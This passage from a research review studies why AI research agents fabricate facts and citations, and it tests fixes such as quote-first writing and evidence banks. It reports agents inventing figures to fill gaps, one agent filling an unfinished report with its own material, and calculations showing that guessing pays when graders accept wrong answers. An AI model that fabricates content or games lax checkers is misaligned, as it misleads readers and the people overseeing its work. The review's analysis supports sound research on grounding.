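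Instructions can encourage the second policy. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt requires a citation at the end of every sentence, and one of Saxena and colleagues' prompts requires at least one for every factual claim. Khan and Bhuyan also let the model reply "I don't know", which Qwen did for 17 to 37% of questions, depending on the dataset, but that option applies only to the whole answer. If the passages support one sentence of an answer but not the next, the model has to omit the second sentence or give it a citation that doesn't support it. Copying passages before writing would avoid this choice, because the model would have a source before it wrote each sentence.

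Letting the citation step edit the text improves support but creates other errors. RARR's edits raised the share of supported sentences by 7 to 15 percentage points and preserved the original meaning in at least 90% of cases, but it tended to keep claims it could not support. An older editor, EFEC, raised support for PaLM's factual answers further, to 48.3%, but preserved the meaning in only 16% of them, often because it condensed several sentences into one or dropped the later ones. Losing unsupported sentences may be acceptable in a research report if the editor keeps the supported ones.

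Some of RARR's edits made correct text wrong. One text correctly said that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* had aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. The search found a page inviting people to watch it on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and PaLM replaced NBC with MeTV. In another text, PaLM corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five.

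## Whether training rewards filling gaps

When no page has a fact that the user wants, an agent can admit the gap or fill it. If it invents a figure, it hasn't misread a source, since it had none to misread. Agents may learn to fill gaps because training and testing score complete answers higher than ones that admit a gap.

### Why guessing pays

The best-known version of this argument comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare language models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. Suppose a model is 30% sure of what Port Ansel's water-saving campaign cost. Its expected scores are

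$$\begin{aligned}\text{guess:}\quad & 0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3\\ \text{"I don't know":}\quad & 0\end{aligned}$$

Under this rule, guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades answers on a ten-point scale, but under the grading instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

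"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0. With $t = 0.75$, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points (the paper mistakenly gives 2). A guess with a 30% chance of being right then has an expected score of −1.8, so the model should decline. The paper also notes that a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because grading that gives no credit for declining still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

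The argument proves which policy gets the best score, but not that any model has learned that policy. Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model under two scoring rules and compare the results, and developers don't have to train with the scoring that benchmarks use. The paper also predicts that models will make things up before anyone rewards them for answers. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only on that text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could therefore preserve the habit rather than create it.

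The incentive is also tiny for the kind of detail that agents invent in reports. A model that knows nothing about the campaign has almost no chance of guessing its exact cost, so a guess and a blank both score about zero. Inventing a figure pays only if the grader accepts some wrong answers. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right and the grader accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers, then

$$\text{expected score of a guess} = p + (1-p)\,a$$

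With $p$ at 1% and $a$ at 40%, a guess earns about 0.41 points on average, nearly all of it from the grader's mistakes. For reports, weak checking may therefore matter more than the lack of credit for blanks.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes other explanations, including a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every input. Since this applies to all models, it can't explain why some agents admit gaps much more often than others, as Zhan and colleagues found. The paper also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice questions are right. If this ability extends to reports, agents could flag more of their weak claims than they do.

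### What raters and users prefer

Developers also train models on human ratings, often through a reward model that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues, without measuring the effect, that reward models learn people's preference for confident, fluent answers, so a plausible made-up answer can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

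*Search Arena* (2025) collected more than 24,000 paired conversations between users and models with web search, along with about 12,000 votes on which answer was better. The number of citations influenced the votes, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims attached to them. Users who vote this way would probably favour an agent that links an unsupported claim to the closest page over one that leaves it unlinked.

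The preference for more links is understandable, since they usually make an answer easier to check and few people will open them all before voting. The votes were on chat models with search, not agents that write long reports. They would affect what agents learn only if developers trained on such votes without checking the sources, and the study doesn't show whether any do.

### FINDER and "strategic" fabrication

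The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* overstates a study's support for the claim that research agents invent details to hide what they don't know. The study is *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by a team at the phone maker OPPO.

The team built a benchmark called FINDER. Seven experts expanded the 100 questions in DeepResearch Bench into longer and stricter tasks, and the team added 419 checklist items for the reports to meet. The team also classified failures in about 1,000 reports from research agents. A model described what had gone wrong in each run, and five models from different companies then labelled the failures. The team merged similar labels into 51 concepts. Three experts labelled samples of up to 54 runs, discussed their disagreements and helped reduce the concepts to 14 categories.

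The largest category, "strategic content fabrication", accounts for 18.95% of failures. This isn't the percentage of claims that were invented, or of reports that contained inventions. The next largest, at 16.30%, is failing to gather enough outside information, which includes relying on memory instead of searching. An invented figure could arguably belong in either category.

The paper defines its first category as agents imitating scholarly work "to create a false impression of credibility". A report can show that a figure has no basis without revealing the agent's purpose in including it. The team also told the models to label failures rather than analyse their causes in depth, so the reasons given in the paper's case studies are mostly guesses.

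In the main example, the task required "authoritative empirical data support", and Kimi K2 wrote that the investor Duan Yongping's family fund had an audited return of 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023. The paper calls the figure "likely fabricated" because such data on private investors usually aren't public. This inference is sensible, but a search that found no source would be stronger evidence.

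Other tasks involved work the agents couldn't do. One required interviews with five to eight industry experts, and another required a research paper of at least 6,000 words with a results section and 30 references. An agent that can't interview anyone has to leave out part of such a report or make it up, so the 19% partly reflects the tasks. Most of the systems also had lower citation accuracy on FINDER than on the original, shorter questions, although the new tasks were harder in several ways.

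The best evidence for gap-filling is a run in which Perplexity's agent had to review 20 years of corrosion inhibitor research using bibliographic databases. According to the paper, the agent recognized that it couldn't get the data but kept to its plan of 11 chapters and filled them with material of its own. This wasn't a failure to read a source, but the agent may have filled the gaps because the task demanded a complete report, not because training had rewarded it for doing so.

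Some of the labels are also wrong. In the paper's sample failure account, Gemini 2.5 Pro lists "Obsidian Bases", a plugin for the note-taking app Obsidian, as invented software, but the plugin is real. Obsidian's *Changelog* (2025) announced it on 21 May 2025, and Obsidian released it publicly on 18 August. Gemini probably mislabeled it because its training data didn't include the plugin.

The experts may have caught such errors later, but the published agreement figures can't show whether they did. These figures measure how closely people agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on reports from two systems, and they range from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. They cover only three broad groups of failures (reasoning, retrieval and generation), with no separate figure for fabrication.

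### Training with rewards for evidence

Some researchers now train agents on the quality of their reports through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several reports on a question and training favours the ones with higher scores. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained an agent with 8 billion parameters on the score

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

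The rubric is a list of about seven criteria that a report on the question should meet. The other parts reward the expected layout, good citations and up to six tool calls.

The rubric part has the flaw that Kalai and colleagues describe. A model judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4 and is told to give 0 to both missing and incorrect content. The citation part discourages filling gaps, because a factual claim without a supporting source scores zero and lowers the average over all claims, while a statement that information is missing probably doesn't need a source. But this penalty is small. The average makes up 60% of the citation score, and the rest depends on whether the links are valid, how they are spread through the text and how many different sources the text cites, up to six.

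Suppose a report has 50 perfectly cited claims and misses one of seven equally weighted criteria. Filling that gap with an unsupported figure lowers the total by $0.2 \times 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{51}$, or about 0.002. If the judge accepts the figure in full, the total rises by $0.5/7$, or about 0.071. A guess therefore raises the expected total if it has more than about a 3% chance of being accepted.

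The judge sees the evidence behind each factual criterion, which should keep that chance low. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues changed three to five facts in each of 750 reports, and the original report scored higher in 94% of the pairs. When they had a model write the criteria from the question and search results, it did so in 87%. This test compares correct reports with false ones, but a better test of the incentive would compare a report that gives a false figure with one that gives no figure.

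Citations improved during training. The table shows results for DeepRubric and DR Tulu on SQAv2, a set of questions about scientific literature. DR Tulu is an earlier agent whose citation reward Zhu and colleagues adapted. Both agents started with a short round of training on example runs.

| | Rubric score | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRubric before reinforcement learning | 78.4 | 83.9 | 61.4 |
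| DeepRubric after 75 steps | 85.3 | 89.3 | 72.1 |
| DeepRubric after 140 steps | 86.4 | 91.5 | 72.2 |
| DR Tulu before reinforcement learning | 81.4 | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu after 1,000 steps | 84.8 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| DR Tulu after 1,900 steps | 89.6 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

If recall is read as a share of claims, the share without adequate support fell from about 39% to 28% for DeepRubric and from 48% to 26% for DR Tulu. Rewarding complete reports therefore doesn't have to make citations worse, at least when the reward also covers citations. It's unclear how much the citation reward contributed, because the main comparisons between versions of DeepRubric all used the same reward formula. Better searching could account for some of the gain. In Khan and Bhuyan's citation test, rewarding only correct short answers had no detectable benefit.

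Over the last 900 steps of DR Tulu's training, the rubric score rose by 4.8 points while both citation scores fell by 2 to 2.4 points. The agent may have begun to meet more criteria with weaker evidence, but the drop in citation scores is small and comes from a single training run.

None of these scores measures willingness to leave gaps. Recall can rise because an agent drops unsupported claims or because it finds sources for them. The training questions also did little to teach DeepRubric to admit gaps. Zhu and colleagues built each question from documents that the agent could search, so the evidence for every factual criterion was available. If the agent failed to find it, the rubric gave no credit for saying so.

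Dr.Credit, the agent described earlier that also earns a reward for finding useful evidence, used the same training data. Its developers, Zhu and colleagues (a different Zhu), report that it scored 3.5 points higher on average than the same model trained only on the quality of its final reports. An agent that finds more evidence has fewer gaps to fill, but the reward for evidence doesn't change what it gains by filling the remaining gaps.

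### Telling a habit from a reading failure

A trace can show that an agent had no evidence for a figure, but not why it supplied one. To separate a habit of filling gaps from a failure to use evidence, an experiment could give an agent fixed notes and change one thing at a time. The table shows what each problem would cause on its own.

| Change | Habit of filling gaps | Failure to use evidence |
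|---|---|---|
| Remove the only source for a figure | The report often has an invented figure | The report admits the gap |
| Keep the source among many similar pages | The report has the right figure | The figure is often wrong or missing |
| Move the source next to the writing instructions | No change, since the figure was already right | The right figure appears more often |
| Remove the source and give credit for admitting gaps | Fewer invented figures | No change, since the report already admitted the gap |

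An agent may well have both problems, overlooking the source in its notes and then inventing a figure. If so, rewarding the agent for admitting gaps would stop it from inventing the figure, but it would report the figure as missing when it could have found it in its notes.

Even a clear habit of filling gaps might come from the original training text or the wording of the task. To test the effect of rewards, researchers would have to train two copies of a model. One copy would get zero points for both missing and false content, while the other would lose points for false content. If the first copy invented more figures when the source was missing, the reward would be the likely cause. The test would also need questions that the notes do answer, because otherwise an agent that always gave up, as Salesforce's often did, would look best.

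No one seems to have published this comparison for research agents. But the prompt alone can have a large effect, as it did when Walters and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the option to say it could not verify a claim.

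## Quote-first and extract-then-write tests

A model that has to cite something for every sentence may link an unsupported claim to the page that matches it most closely. In quote-first writing, the model first copies passages from its sources, then writes only from those passages. For example, an agent reporting on Port Ansel would copy "38 percent of households cut their water use in 2024" from the survey page and save it with the link before writing its sentence.

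The idea is older than research agents. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) browsed the web, saved quotations and wrote its answer from them. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) as backing each answer as a whole with short passages from documents.

### What each cause predicts

If a particular step causes errors, changing that step should reduce them. The proposed causes make different predictions about quote-first writing:

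| Cause | Expected effect on errors |
|---|---|
| Memory displacing retrieved text | Fewer, because the remembered 31 percent is in none of the copied passages |
| Citations attached after drafting | Fewer, because every sentence starts from a known source |
| Training that rewards a full-looking report | Fewer, if the writer may leave out a point for which it has no passage |
| Evidence lost in long inputs | Fewer wrong figures, but a passage that the model overlooks while copying never reaches the report |
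| Studies merged in synthesis | Fewer only if each sentence draws on few passages |
| Answering from search snippets | No change unless the agent has to copy from opened pages |
| Poor source pages | No change, because the agent copies the wrong 83 percent exactly |

Several causes predict the same improvement, so a lower error rate alone can't show which of them was at work.

### Answers made of copied sentences

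*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the strictest version, in which the answer consists mostly of copied text. It compared three prompts that told the model to copy with more ordinary prompts, including one that asked for citations, on three sets of questions with supplied texts.

The table shows averages for DeepSeek-V3, the largest of the four models. Two automatic checkers produced the support score. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a lower value usually means smoother prose. The last column gives ratings from a tournament in which a model judge compared answers for two kinds of distortion, which appear to be twisted facts and false causal links. Higher ratings are better.

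| Prompt | Support score | Perplexity | Distortion rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with citations | 74.6 | 31.3 | 1,477 |
| Copy relevant sentences and put them in order | 91.0 | 40.3 | 1,573 |
| Copy sentences and write short transitions between them | 80.5 | 32.8 | 1,390 |
| Draft, then revise until the answer copies enough | 88.9 | 26.1 | 1,583 |

All three copying prompts raised the support score, but the version with transitions had the worst distortion rating. A transition such as "as a result" can connect two accurate sentences in a way neither source does. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. With Qwen2.5 72B, the transitions made little difference compared with the citation prompt, and with Mistral 7B, the version with transitions did better.

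The support scores are also hard to interpret, because a copied sentence is almost certain to pass. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, separated copied sentences from those that models had written themselves. According to human labels on one set of answers, 1.9% of the copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the others. If $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that their sources support, the overall support rate is

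$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

At these error rates, copying 70% of sentences instead of 40% lowers a model's share of unsupported sentences from 8.1% to 5.0%, even if the sentences it writes itself are as unreliable as before.

Pham and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward for supported sentences. The support rate rose from 87% to 99%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of copied words rose from 39% to 73%. The answers contained the expected facts 28% of the time, down from 46%. A different reward, given only for supported sentences that the model had written itself and that added information beyond the question, avoided this. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, it cut the error rate of self-written sentences by a median of 38%, and the models wrote more supported sentences of their own.

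Copying may still be worthwhile because it gives readers fewer unsupported sentences. But a higher support score is weak evidence about causes unless the researchers separately score the sentences the model wrote itself.

Long and colleagues more directly tested the prediction that copying reduces errors from memory. They trained models on 365 questions to prefer answers that copied heavily from a text, then gave them texts with false statements. In one test, the trained Llama 3 8B followed the text on 92.8% of the questions, compared with 67.1% when it was instead prompted to rely on the text. This fits the prediction, but the training also rewarded the answer given in the text, and 241 of the 365 examples came from the same collection as the test. The model may therefore have learned to trust its text, even if copying contributed little. If so, it would presumably also trust false figures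 from a content farm.

### Choosing passages for each sentence

Slobodkin and colleagues let the model write its own sentences, but only after it had chosen the evidence. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The model copies out relevant passages, some shorter than a sentence. A program searches for each one in the documents and discards any that it can't find.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence of the answer.
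3. The model writes one sentence from each group, taking into account the sentences it has already written. The passages in the group become the citation.

They compared this with ALCE, a method in which the model cites whole documents while it writes. Both methods used an early version of Gemini. For the human evaluation, they chose a variant that plans and writes in one response after selecting the passages.

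| Human evaluation | ALCE | Attribute First |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported sentences, answers to questions | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Fully supported sentences, summaries of several documents | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Time to check the support, answers | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Time to check the support, summaries | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |

The method improved support in answers but reduced it in summaries. This fits the prediction about merging, since a summary sentence is more likely to combine documents. In the automatic evaluation, the cited passages averaged 75 tokens per summary sentence and 48 per answer sentence, so the summary sentences probably drew on more material.

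The comparison also holds the new method to a stricter standard. An ALCE sentence passes if support appears anywhere in the cited documents, which averaged more than 800 tokens per sentence in the summaries, while the new method's sentences have to match the short passages. Of the 109 sentences that failed, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence of the source or the next one. The model could still see this text because the prompt marked the chosen passages without removing the rest of the documents. Many of these failures therefore came from nearby text rather than the model's memory.

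An automatic checker measured a much larger improvement for answers, from 49.8% to 89.3%. Part of this may be an artefact of input length, because ALCE's citations in that test averaged 2,153 tokens per sentence. In *GenerationPrograms*, Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) later avoided the same checker for such answers because it can't process long inputs.

Wan and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Slobodkin's, restrict the writer further. GPT-4o first writes a small program for each sentence of the answer, specifying which source sentences to use and whether to paraphrase, shorten, merge or copy them. A separate call to the model then carries out each operation with only those sentences as its source. The citation comes from the program, so the writer can't omit it or cite a different page.

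| Citing whole documents | ALCE | GenerationPrograms |
|---|---|---|
| Citation F1, short factual questions | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| Citation F1, longer questions | 55.4% | 94.4% |
| Sentences without a citation, short factual questions | 25.8% | 0% |
| Sentences without a citation, longer questions | 40.0% | 0% |

Here, F1 combines citation recall and precision. Much of the improvement comes from citing more sentences. On the longer questions, ALCE left 40% of its sentences uncited, so its recall could not exceed 60% and its F1 could not exceed 75%, even with perfect citations on the rest. The rise to 94.4% therefore doesn't mean that the model fabricated that much less.

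When a checker examined the individual rewriting operations, it found that the inputs supported the result in 85.8% of operations for the short factual questions and 95.5% for the longer ones. GPT-4o therefore seems to have added or changed something in roughly 5 to 14% of cases. Long inputs can't explain these errors, because GPT-4o had only a few sentences to work from each time, but the checker's own mistakes may account for some of them.

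Another result weakens the case that planning from sources is necessary. Wan and colleagues had ALCE write five answers and let the checker choose the best. On the short factual questions, this raised ALCE's F1 for citations to single sentences from 54.2% to 77.9%, close to GenerationPrograms' 79.4%. The same checker chose and graded these answers, which favours them. On the longer questions, where a different model graded the answers, ALCE reached 69.3%, compared with 82.8% for GenerationPrograms.

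Checking also seems to matter more than selection for citation quality in *VeriCite* (2025). The method drafts an answer, selects supporting evidence and checks whether the evidence supports each statement. In a test with Llama 3 8B, removing the selection step mainly made the answers less correct. Removing the check hardly affected correctness but made the citations much worse.

### Quoting after the claim

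A model required to give an exact quotation may still write its claim first. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had two small models write a claim and then copy a supporting passage. On biomedical questions, Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 58% for citing the right documents but only 6% for quoting the right passages. The 6% may be too low, because the reference list could have left out other passages that supported the claim.

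Small models also often changed a few words when copying. A program that replaced each near match with the closest real passage raised the second score to 24%. This repair ensures that the quotation is real, but the model may still have based the claim on something else.

*OmniTrace* (2026) tested whether models use the evidence they cite by hiding parts of the input. For documents, hiding the parts a tracing method had identified as important did 1.7 times as much damage as hiding an equal number of parts the model had cited. Quotations are better evidence of what a model used when it can read only the quotations as it writes, though it can still add things from memory.

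### Evidence banks in research agents

Research agents collect far more text than the models in these tests, so some developers store the evidence outside the context. *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent from Alibaba. For each page the agent selects, a model writes a short summary for the planner and extracts quotations and data for an evidence bank. The planner alternates between searching and revising an outline, and attaches numbered pieces of evidence to each section. For each section, a writer then retrieves the attached evidence, writes the text, and clears the evidence from its context before starting the next.

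Li and colleagues compared this section-by-section writer with one that had the whole evidence bank in its context. On DeepResearch Bench, the section-by-section writer's citation accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 86.7% for the other, so it had about half the share of failed citations. On a second benchmark, it scored 98.7 for support, compared with 91.0.

The comparison tests whether a smaller, more relevant context helps, not whether extraction does, because both writers worked from evidence that the agent had already extracted. The explanations based on long inputs and merged studies both predict that such a context would help. The comparison can't separate them, because removing other sections' evidence both shortens the input and removes studies that the writer could confuse. The scoring may also contribute to the result. The benchmark checks one citation at a time, and *A Tale of Two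 Graphs* (2026) warns that this can mark down claims built from several sources. If the writer with the full bank combined more sources per sentence, it would lose points even for correct sentences.

The choice of model affected citation accuracy much more than the choice of writing method. With the same procedure, accuracy was 93.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, 66.1% for gpt-oss-120b and 25.0% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After Li and colleagues trained the Qwen model on about 6,400 successful planning and writing runs, its accuracy rose to 85.9%. A procedure can therefore fail because the model doesn't follow it.

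A writing model can still make errors within a section when its evidence is narrowed. STORM, an earlier system that writes Wikipedia-style articles, retrieves sources separately for each section. Rao and colleagues report that it reached about 85% citation recall and precision, and that the remaining errors were mostly unsupported connections between sources and inaccurate paraphrases rather than invented sources.

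*VeriTrace* (2026) restricts its writers more tightly. The planner receives only an index of the evidence, and each section's writer receives only the exact quotations attached to its planned points. Unlike Gemini in the Attribute First experiment, this writer can't include a detail from the sentence after a quotation in the source.

*PANINI-DR* (2026) separated the quality of the evidence from the quality of the writing by having the same model, gpt-oss-120b, answer questions from the saved evidence of four research systems. PANINI-DR's evidence led to the best answers on all three question sets. Because the same model wrote all the answers, the difference must come from what the systems had saved or how they presented it. The test did not measure whether citations supported the answers.

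### Two repairs to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues ran the most direct test on a long-report agent. They used their error tracing to choose two repairs to AI-Q and tested each separately on 50 questions. In the first, they replaced the researchers' notes with passages copied from the pages the notes cited. The notes had been AI-Q's least reliable text and the copied passages its most reliable. In the second, they kept the notes and told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. The values after ± are standard errors.

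| | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality (RACE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Copied passages in place of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| One added instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Hirsch and colleagues call these improvements substantial, but the standard errors are large. For the first repair, the gain in recall is 5.2 points, and its standard error is

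$$\sqrt{3.9^2 + 4.1^2 - 2r\,(3.9)(4.1)}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two versions' scores on the same questions. If $r$ is zero, the standard error is 5.7 points, larger than the gain itself. The gain would meet the usual 95% standard only if $r$ were at least about 0.78. Some correlation is likely, because a hard question is hard for both versions, but the published figures don't show how much. The 6.5-point gain in precision is more convincing, since a correlation of about 0.17 would be enough.

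Even if the gains are real, we learn little from the two repairs about the effect of quoting, because adding one sentence raised recall as much as replacing all the notes did. Both repairs may have worked mainly by reducing uncited statements. Testing them together would show whether they fix the same errors.

After the added instruction, the orchestrator's share of the remaining errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, and missing or incomplete citations fell from 70% to 60% of its errors. Combined with the recall figures, these results suggest that the orchestrator introduced unsupported content in about 9 of every 100 sentences needing a citation, both before and after the change. This estimate is rough because the original tracing covered only 20 of the questions, but it suggests that the instruction mostly fixed citations and did little to reduce unsupported content.

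The researchers' share of the errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. This could happen even if their notes got no worse, because when the orchestrator keeps a link it would previously have dropped, the trace can continue to the note and reveal a fault there.

### Exact quotations that mislead

A quotation can match its source word for word and still mislead. Zhang, Wan and Bansal made this point about summaries built from copied sentences in *Extractive is not Faithful* (2023). As Hirsch and colleagues summarize it, taking a passage out of a longer text can remove context the reader needs, making the passage unclear or even false.

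The Port Ansel snippet that gives 52 percent but omits the words about water meters could be such a quotation. A program that searches the page for the quotation will find it, but the writer will see nothing about meters.

Pronouns cause similar trouble. If a page describes two towns and continues "It cut its use by a third", the copied sentence doesn't show which town "it" refers to. An agent could then attribute the result to the wrong town, so copying can itself lead to merging errors.

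Hirsch and colleagues checked copied passages for missing context by asking a judge whether the full document supported each one. The low fault rates for copied passages in AI-Q and MS-Agent come from this test and may be underestimates, because a judge that finds the same words in the document could easily accept a passage without considering how a reader would understand it out of context.

Copying more text around each passage should help. When Slobodkin and colleagues extended their passages to full sentences, the automatic support score rose. Longer excerpts also helped in Chaganti's test, but the agent still cited only about 40% of the reference sources, because its search had not found the others.

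### Costs

Strict copying can produce awkward prose. With Mistral 7B, copied sentences in a new order had an average perplexity of 47, compared with 19 for ordinary answers with citations. The prompt that let the model revise its draft lowered this to 21. Slobodkin and colleagues found no loss of fluency when the model wrote its own sentences, although people rated the answers slightly less helpful (4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.7).

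Restricting the writer can also remove useful content. In GenerationPrograms, the share of expected short answers in the text fell from 44% to 41%. For the longer questions, a score for word overlap with a reference answer fell from 39.4 to 32.3, but Wan and colleagues report a smaller decrease when people or stronger models judged correctness. Extracting the relevant sentences from each document before planning raised the overlap score to 38.4, but citation F1 fell from 94.4% to 87.7%.

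Extra steps also take time and computation. Attribute First calls the model several times per answer and is slower than writing directly. For long reports, however, selecting evidence may reduce how much text the model has to process. WebWeaver's evidence bank had about 67,000 tokens per report, and its writer took about 25 steps. If the whole bank stayed in the context at every step, the writer would process about 1.7 million tokens of evidence, before any savings from reusing earlier computation.

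### Testing one change at a time

Most of these methods change several parts of the process at once. A developer can use one that lowers the error rate without knowing why it works, but researchers have to change one part at a time to learn the cause. GenerationPrograms, for example, adds a plan, gives the writer less text, limits the sources for each sentence and attaches the citations automatically. This combination produced better citations than ALCE, but the results don't show how much each part contributed.

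A cleaner experiment would give the same pages to four versions of one writer. The first would write directly from the full pages. The second would copy passages first but still see the pages, so comparing it with the first would isolate the effect of copying. The third would see only the copied passages, so comparing it with the second would show the effect of the surrounding text, which can both provide useful context and distract. The fourth would see the same passages as the third but could use only one per sentence. If many of the errors come from merging passages, the fourth version should show the largest drop in errors.

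All four versions should make about the same number of claims, because a shorter or vaguer report has fewer chances to fail. The researchers should also apply the same citation check to each and score copied sentences separately from the writer's own. Altering a fact on the pages, as described earlier, would also test whether the writer relies on memory. No published study of research agents seems to have made all these comparisons.
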